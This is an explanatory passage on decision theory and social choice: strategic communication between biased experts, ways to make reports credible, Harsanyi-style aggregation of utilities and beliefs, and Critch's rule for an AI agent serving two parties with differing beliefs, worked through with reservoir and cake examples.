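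MacAskill and Moorhouse question the common intuition that humans would converge on values with each other but not with aliens or AI systems. What humans have in common is too vague to lead them all to one precise set of values. If all humans did converge, the likely explanation would be something that could also influence other minds, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think it more likely that either hardly anyone would converge or a reasonably large share of humans, aliens and AI systems would. They recommend planning mainly for broad convergence because people could do more good in that case, but this is not evidence that it would happen.

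## Communication and compromise between agents with different values

People whose values do not converge still have to learn from each other and make decisions together, and their different values make both harder. Different values can even stop people from agreeing about the facts, because the results about conversation assume that everyone announces her true posterior, and people who want different things may have reason to misreport theirs.

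Bob's forecast, which only he has seen, is an example. If Alice knew that it gave a warning, she would raise her probability of drought to 0.5 and favour building the reservoir. If she knew that it gave no warning, she would oppose building, because only 2 of the 84 states without a warning have a drought. Bob opposes building in both cases, so if Alice believed whatever he said, he would always tell her that there was no warning. She can work this out, so she learns nothing from him and her probability stays at 0.1, even when he has seen a warning and his own posterior is 0.5.

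Alice and Bob have a common prior, reason perfectly and can talk for as long as they like, but still disagree about the chance of a drought. Aumann's theorem allows this because Bob's posterior never becomes common knowledge.

### How much a biased expert can say

People's interests usually conflict only in part. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an expert can communicate in such cases. In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver must act on.

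Suppose the town has decided to build a reservoir and the council must choose its size, on a scale from 0 to 1. An engineer knows the best size for the town, s. The council knows only that every size is equally likely to be best. The council's loss is (size − s)². The engineer would like the reservoir to be larger by b, so her loss is (size − s − b)². She can say anything without penalty, and the council cannot check it.

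The engineer cannot credibly report the exact size. If the council believed her, she would add b to the true figure. If it subtracted b to correct for this, she would add 2b, and so on. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where each side does the best it can given what the other does, she in effect divides the scale into intervals and reveals only which one contains s. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in part of the original proof, but the theorem still holds.

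When the council hears which interval contains s, it builds the size in the middle. Suppose two neighbouring intervals meet at t, the lower one has length L and the upper one has length L′. If s is exactly t, the engineer must be indifferent between the two messages. Her ideal size, t + b, must therefore be halfway between the two midpoints, t − L/2 and t + L′/2. This gives

t + b = t + (L′ − L)/4, and so L′ = L + 4b.

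Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length x, their lengths add up to Nx + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since x has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

For b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 with two intervals and 1.2 with three, so the engineer has at most two credible messages. The lower interval has length (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3. She says "small" if s is below 0.3 and "large" if it is above, and the council builds 0.15 or 0.65. If s is exactly 0.3, she wants 0.4, which is halfway between those two sizes.

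| Engineer's bias b | Most messages possible | Council's average loss | Council's loss if the engineer chooses the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.0625 |

When b is 0.25 or more, the engineer has only one message, which carries no information, so she cannot tell the council anything. Even a bias of 0.01 leaves her only seven messages, and these are much less precise for large reservoirs than for small ones, with the lowest interval about 0.02 long and the highest about 0.26.

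Other equilibria have fewer messages, including one in which the council ignores everything the engineer says. Crawford and Sobel showed that before the engineer learns s, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most messages, and that in this equilibrium the council does better the closer her preferences are to its own. The council's distrust also hurts the engineer. With b = 0.1, her average loss is 0.041, but it would be only 0.01 if she could commit to telling the truth.

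If the council lets her choose the size, she builds s + b, so the council's loss is always b² (last column of the table). In all three cases this is better for the council than listening to her and then deciding, and it remains better until b is about 0.29. People who cannot agree about the facts may therefore both gain by letting the one who knows the facts decide.

### Making reports credible

The engineer's problem is that she can say anything without penalty, and her words prove nothing. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models of this kind with models in which people can withhold evidence but cannot lie. It traces the latter to work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981.

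Suppose the engineer has a certified survey that proves the value of s, and she can either show it or say nothing. If the council responded to silence by building a reservoir of size a, she would do better to show the survey whenever s is above a. Silence would then mean that s is at most a, and lower on average, so the council should build something smaller than a. The same argument applies to every a above zero. In equilibrium, the council treats silence as proof that s is zero, and the engineer shows the survey whenever s is above zero.

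This works only if the council is sure that the engineer has a survey. Suppose she has one with probability 1/2 and, if she has none, cannot prove it. The council then builds a reservoir of 0.48 when she is silent, and she hides the survey whenever s is between 0.28 and 0.48. (Below 0.28, even she would find a reservoir of 0.48 too large.) She can benefit from hiding it because the council must allow for the possibility that a silent engineer is honest and has no survey.

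Alice could also pay Bob for accuracy, using the scoring rule that failed to reveal Mr. Smith's belief about his wife's operation. She would pay him at most $100, and less the further his answer is from what happens. If he has seen a warning and says 0.5, he expects $75. If he pretends that there was no warning and says 2/84, he expects about $52. Alice can therefore trust him only if she knows that stopping the reservoir is worth less to him than the roughly $23 he would lose by lying.

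Asking Bob to bet has the same limit. If he thought the chance of a drought was 2/84, he would gladly agree to pay $30 if there is a drought and receive $1 if there is not. If his posterior is actually 0.5, he expects to lose $14.50 on this bet, but he may accept the loss to keep Alice from building. Payments and bets also need a result that both sides can observe, so they don't help with the claim that the valley matters for its own sake.

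A less obvious remedy is to make communication unreliable. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes Roger Myerson's example of a sender whose carrier pigeon arrives only half the time. She sends it in only one of two possible situations. If the pigeon were reliable, silence would prove that she was in the other situation, and she would rather mislead the receiver by sending the bird than reveal this. But since pigeons get lost, silence leaves the receiver unsure, and he chooses a middle course. This suits her well enough that she has no reason to lie.

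Blume and colleagues found that in the engineer's case, a small chance that her message gets garbled makes both sides better off for almost every bias. With the right amount of noise, they do as well as they could with any impartial mediator, though the engineer still does not reveal everything she knows.

### Adding up utilities

Now suppose that Alice and Bob do trust each other and agree that the probability of a drought is 0.5. Alice still wants the reservoir and Bob still opposes it. Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 about what a group in this position can do. As Gilboa and colleagues explain, he assumed that

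- each member maximises expected utility,
- the group also has preferences that maximise the expected value of some utility function,
- everyone uses the same probabilities, and
- if every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group.

The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions:

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ,

plus a constant that makes no difference to any choice.

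The last assumption means that the group's utility for an option depends only on how much utility the option gives each member. Suppose the group tosses a coin to choose between two options. Each member's expected utility is then the average of her utilities for the two options, and the group's expected utility is the average of its own. The function from the members' utilities to the group's must therefore preserve averages, and only a weighted sum plus a constant does this. The weights are positive if the group also prefers one option to another whenever some members prefer it and none prefer the other.

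If Alice has weight w and Bob has 1 − w, the group's expected utility for building at p = 0.5 is 4w − 2(1 − w). This is positive when w is above 1/3, though the threshold changes with p.

| Alice's weight | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pair build when p is above | 3/4 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/6 |

The theorem cannot determine what the weights should be, because each person's scale is arbitrary. If we double all of Bob's numbers, he makes the same choices, but the pair now build at p = 0.5 only if Alice's weight is above 1/2. The theorem also does not determine who belongs to the group. With equal weights on the original scales, Alice and Bob build at p = 0.5, but if Carol joins them, the total is 4 − 2 − 3.5 = −1.5 and they don't build.

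One way to set the weights is to compare how much the reservoir would improve each person's life, but people's choices do not reveal this, and Harsanyi's attempt to derive it from shared extended preferences failed. Another way is to rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. According to *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024), Brandl derived such a rule, *relative utilitarianism*, in 2021. Alice's utilities range from −2 to 10 and Bob's from −6 to 2, so at p = 0.5 building is worth 4/12 to her and −2/8 to him. The sum is positive, so they build.

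The rule treats people equally in one sense, but its results depend on which outcomes we include. Suppose we add a hospital, which Alice values at 22 and Bob at 0. The range of her values doubles, so building the reservoir is now worth only 4/24 to her, and the pair decide against it even though nothing about the reservoir has changed.

Bargaining can also determine the weights. If the town will build only if both agree, Bob has no reason to accept a weight for Alice above 1/3 at p = 0.5 without getting something in return. If Alice could build without him, he would have to accept much less. Weights set this way reflect what each person can do without the other, which may have little to do with what is fair.

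### When beliefs differ as well

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group's members assign the same probabilities to events. If they don't, the requirement that the group respect unanimous preferences becomes much harder to meet.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, considered groups that form a joint probability function from the members' probabilities and a joint utility function from their utilities. They required the group to adopt any probability that all its members share, and never to choose an act if every member prefers another. The only procedures for combining beliefs that meet these conditions adopt the beliefs of one member, whatever the others think.

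Mongin proved a related result in 1995 for groups that satisfy Savage's axioms. If the members' beliefs and values differ enough, a group that always follows their unanimous strict preferences must take either its probabilities or its utilities from a single member. If the group must also be indifferent whenever all its members are, and must follow any member's preference when no other member has the opposite preference, it cannot satisfy the axioms.

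The duel between the two gentlemen illustrates why. Each assigns a utility of 1 to killing the other and −5 to being killed. If each is 90% sure that he will win, fighting has an expected utility of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for both, so both prefer to fight. But if the group gives their utilities equal weight, a fight is worth (1 − 5)/2 = −2 whoever wins, so no belief about the odds could make it attractive. If the group adopts one man's 90%, it favours the duel only if it also gives him more than 11/12 of the weight, so it would have to nearly ignore the other man to respect the preference they share.

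Most writers respond by giving up the demand that the group always respect unanimity, because they think a rational group must satisfy Savage's axioms. Mongin gave a separate reason, arguing that a group needs grounds for its preference and can get them only from its members' grounds. When unanimity is spurious, as in his story of the bridge, the members' grounds contradict each other, so their shared preference for an act gives the group no reason to choose it.

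Gilboa and colleagues proposed a repair in 2004. They require the group to follow its members only when it chooses between *lotteries*, which are acts whose outcomes depend on events to which all the members assign the same probability. The duel is not a lottery, because the men disagree about who would win. This restriction removes the impossibility. If all the members are indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be too. This condition holds exactly when the group's utility and probability functions are each a weighted sum of its members' functions, with the weights for probabilities adding up to one.

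Surprisingly, a condition about agreed probabilities settles what the group does with probabilities that its members dispute. The first step in the proof is to show that if every member gives an event E a probability of 1/2, the group must too. If the group gave E a higher probability and preferred outcome x to outcome y, it would prefer an act that leads to x if E happens and y otherwise to an act that does the reverse. But every member is indifferent between the two acts, since both give an even chance of x or y, so the group's preference would violate the condition. The rest of the proof extends this result from 1/2 to all other probabilities, relying on the fact that events can be divided as finely as we like.

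A group can weight its members' beliefs differently from their values. Suppose Alice puts the probability of a drought at 0.9, Bob puts it at 0.5, and the group gives them equal weight on both beliefs and values. The group then uses a probability of 0.7, which is above the threshold of 2/5, so the group builds. If Bob turned out to be a much better forecaster, the group could move its probability closer to his without giving his interests any more weight.

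Even agreement about probabilities can be misleading. In an example from Mongin (the one-in-ten figure is added here), one ball in ten in an urn is white. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, then estimate the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even. Both drew white. Each thinks the other probably didn't, so each gives "even" a probability of 0.1. An outsider who hears both estimates can infer that both people drew white, since anyone who drew another colour would have said 0.9. The outsider can therefore be certain that the number is even, though both people consider it improbable.

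*Bayesian social aggregation* reports that Mongin and Marcus Pivato call this problem "complementary ignorance", and it also affects the 2004 repair. Both people are as willing to bet on "even" as on one particular face of a ten-sided die. Because they agree on the probability, their group must also be indifferent between the two bets, even though their combined evidence shows that the bet on "even" is sure to win. If they tell each other their probabilities before the group decides, both raise their probability of "even" to 1 and the problem disappears. Mongin suspected that no fixed number of exchanges would be enough in more complicated cases, and he connected this with Aumann's theorem, which requires common knowledge.

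*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes a different change to the conditions, which Danan and colleagues proposed in 2016. Under their principle, the group follows its members' shared preference when they have the same tastes over the relevant outcomes, even if their beliefs differ. The group again adds up its members' utilities, but its beliefs can be a set of probability functions, each an average of the members' beliefs.

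Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, considered groups that must also update by conditioning, which weighted averages of probabilities generally fail to do. Suppose one member gives a drought a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2, so the group's average is 0.5. They then see evidence that is four times as likely if a drought is coming. The members move to 0.94 and 0.5, which average 0.72, but conditioning the group's own 0.5 on the evidence gives 0.8. Dietrich showed that, given some mild conditions, the group must combine beliefs *geometrically*, which in this case means taking the square root of the product of the two members' odds. Their odds are 4 and 1/4 before the evidence and 16 and 1 after it. The group's odds therefore rise from 1 to 4, and its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, which agrees with conditioning. Utilities still combine as a weighted sum.

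### Giving more weight to the better predictor

These repairs all allow the group to reject some options that everyone prefers. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, instead asked what two parties should do if they want to miss no chance of mutual gain. He had in mind two countries that might share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own, but the result applies to any agent or contract that acts for two parties. Their policy must be efficient, meaning that neither can gain unless the other loses, like the starting allocation in the no-trade theorem.

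Critch's example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0, and neither cares what colour it is. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot and a 10% chance that it will look green, while Bob's probabilities are the other way round. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets a utility of 20. If they instead program it to give Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each has an expected utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

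No fixed weights produce this result. If Alice's weight is above 2/3, the robot always gives her the whole cake, and if it is below 1/3, it always gives Bob the whole cake. In between, it always cuts the cake in half. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two acts tie for best, but *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that no way of choosing between them gives both Alice and Bob 27.

To see what an efficient policy must do, suppose the parties can choose between policies at random. An efficient policy then maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some weights, where each party's expected utility uses her own probabilities. Each expected utility is a sum over the observations that the robot might make, so the policy must maximise, after each observation o,

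w₁P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o) × E₂[U₂ | o].

In effect, the robot multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the robot has seen. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.9 and Bob's 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while cutting it in half scores 20. If there were a series of cakes and the parties thought their colours independent, two red cakes in a row would make Alice's weight 81 times Bob's, and a red and a green would leave the weights equal. When the parties have the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are always equal, so the relative weights never change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

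Critch assumes that the parties have common knowledge of each other's beliefs and still disagree. By Aumann's theorem, they must then have different priors, or one of the theorem's other assumptions must fail. If Alice thought Bob knew something about the cake, she should revise her probability before agreeing to the policy. Critch also notes that efficiency alone is a weak requirement, since a policy that serves Alice and ignores Bob is efficient if any change that helped Bob would make Alice worse off.

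The policy is a bet, and after the robot sees a red cake, Bob would like to cancel it. Critch and Russell think that many contracts between people with different beliefs contain hidden bets like this one, and that such contracts succeed only if the parties keep to them after one of them has lost the bet.

Such a bet may not really benefit both people. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) point out that tastes cannot be wrong, but when people trade because their beliefs conflict, at least one of them may be mistaken. They count a change as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and some single belief would justify everyone's preference. The cake policy fails this test because Alice does better than with half a cake only if the probability of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3. The farmer's sale of her harvest to the grain dealer passes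 because both of them gain if the chance of a drought is 1/2.

### Acting as if values were shared

Demski takes Critch's result further, suggesting that people who negotiate until no mutual gains remain will behave as if they had a common prior and shared preferences. "Right" could then mean what everyone would agree on at the end of such a negotiation, much as some pragmatists define truth as what scientists would eventually agree on.

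His argument about beliefs begins with a bookmaker who profits from a disagreement. If Alice gives a drought a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.5, the bookmaker can buy a ticket from Bob for 60 cents that pays $1 in a drought, and sell it to Alice for 80 cents. The bookmaker makes 20 cents whether or not there is a drought. If Alice and Bob instead traded with each other at 70 cents, each would expect to gain 20 cents rather than 10.

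Suppose Alice and Bob each have $100 and a utility equal to the logarithm of their money. At 70 cents a ticket, Alice will buy about 95 tickets from Bob, and then both will want to stop.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Money if there is a drought | $129 | $71 |
| Money if there is no drought | $33 | $167 |
| Belief that their next small bets suggest | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Actual belief | 0.9 | 0.5 |

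After the trade, each would buy a small further bet that pays $1 in a drought only for less than 70 cents, and would sell one only for more than 70 cents. An observer who assumed that a dollar is worth the same in every state would conclude that both think the chance of a drought is 0.7. But neither has changed their mind. An extra dollar is now worth much more to Alice if there is no drought, because she would be short of money, and the reverse is true for Bob. Mr. Smith's bets on his wife's operation are misleading for the same reason.

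Demski accepts that this argument covers only disagreements about things people can observe. He adds that two people could bet on a moral question if both expected to agree on the answer eventually, but admits that this assumes the agreement at issue.

The shared preferences are even less like real agreement. Critch describes how to treat the robot as a single agent with one prior and one utility function by inventing a hidden fact. This fact determines whether Alice's beliefs describe the world and the robot ought to satisfy Alice, or Bob's do and it ought to satisfy Bob. When the robot sees a red cake, it seems to learn something about whom it should serve. Critch calls the hidden fact a fiction and notes that Alice and Bob may keep their own utility functions fixed throughout. He also suggests that people may be following a similar process when they feel they have discovered the answer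 to a moral question by observing the world.

The robot's apparent utility function summarizes Alice and Bob's agreement and belongs to neither of them. It favors giving Alice the cake if her beliefs were right, but Alice wants the cake whether she was right or not, and Bob wants it for himself.

Even agents who share all their beliefs can compromise without coming to share values. Suppose Alice and Bob sign a contract to use equal weights and build the reservoir when p is above 2/5. From then on, they support the same decisions and may look like people who want the same thing. But if p is 0.3, the contract rules out building, and Alice would still rather have the reservoir. If she could build it secretly at no cost, she would, unless she also cares about keeping her word. If Bob moved away and released her from the contract, she would go back to building whenever p is above 1/6. If their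 values had converged, she would still count his original concerns, because they would have become hers.

A compromise also depends on what each party could do without it. If a change in the law let Alice build alone, she could demand a larger weight in the next contract, even though neither her preferences nor Bob's had changed. Defining "right" as the outcome of negotiation therefore makes it depend partly on power. Demski proposes as an axiom that when preferences differ, the right thing to do is to take all of them into account. This rules out ignoring the weak, but it is a moral principle that an ideal Bayesian reasoner can reject without being incoherent.

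Compromise gives people a new reason to mislead each other. Critch warns that parties may exaggerate how much a decision matters to them or how well they could do without an agreement. If Alice convinces Bob that she cares twice as much as she does, her utilities in their contract become 20 and −4, and they build when p is above 10/32, or about 0.31, instead of 0.4. Bob may suspect this and discount what she tells him about her farm, just as she discounts what he tells her about the forecast.
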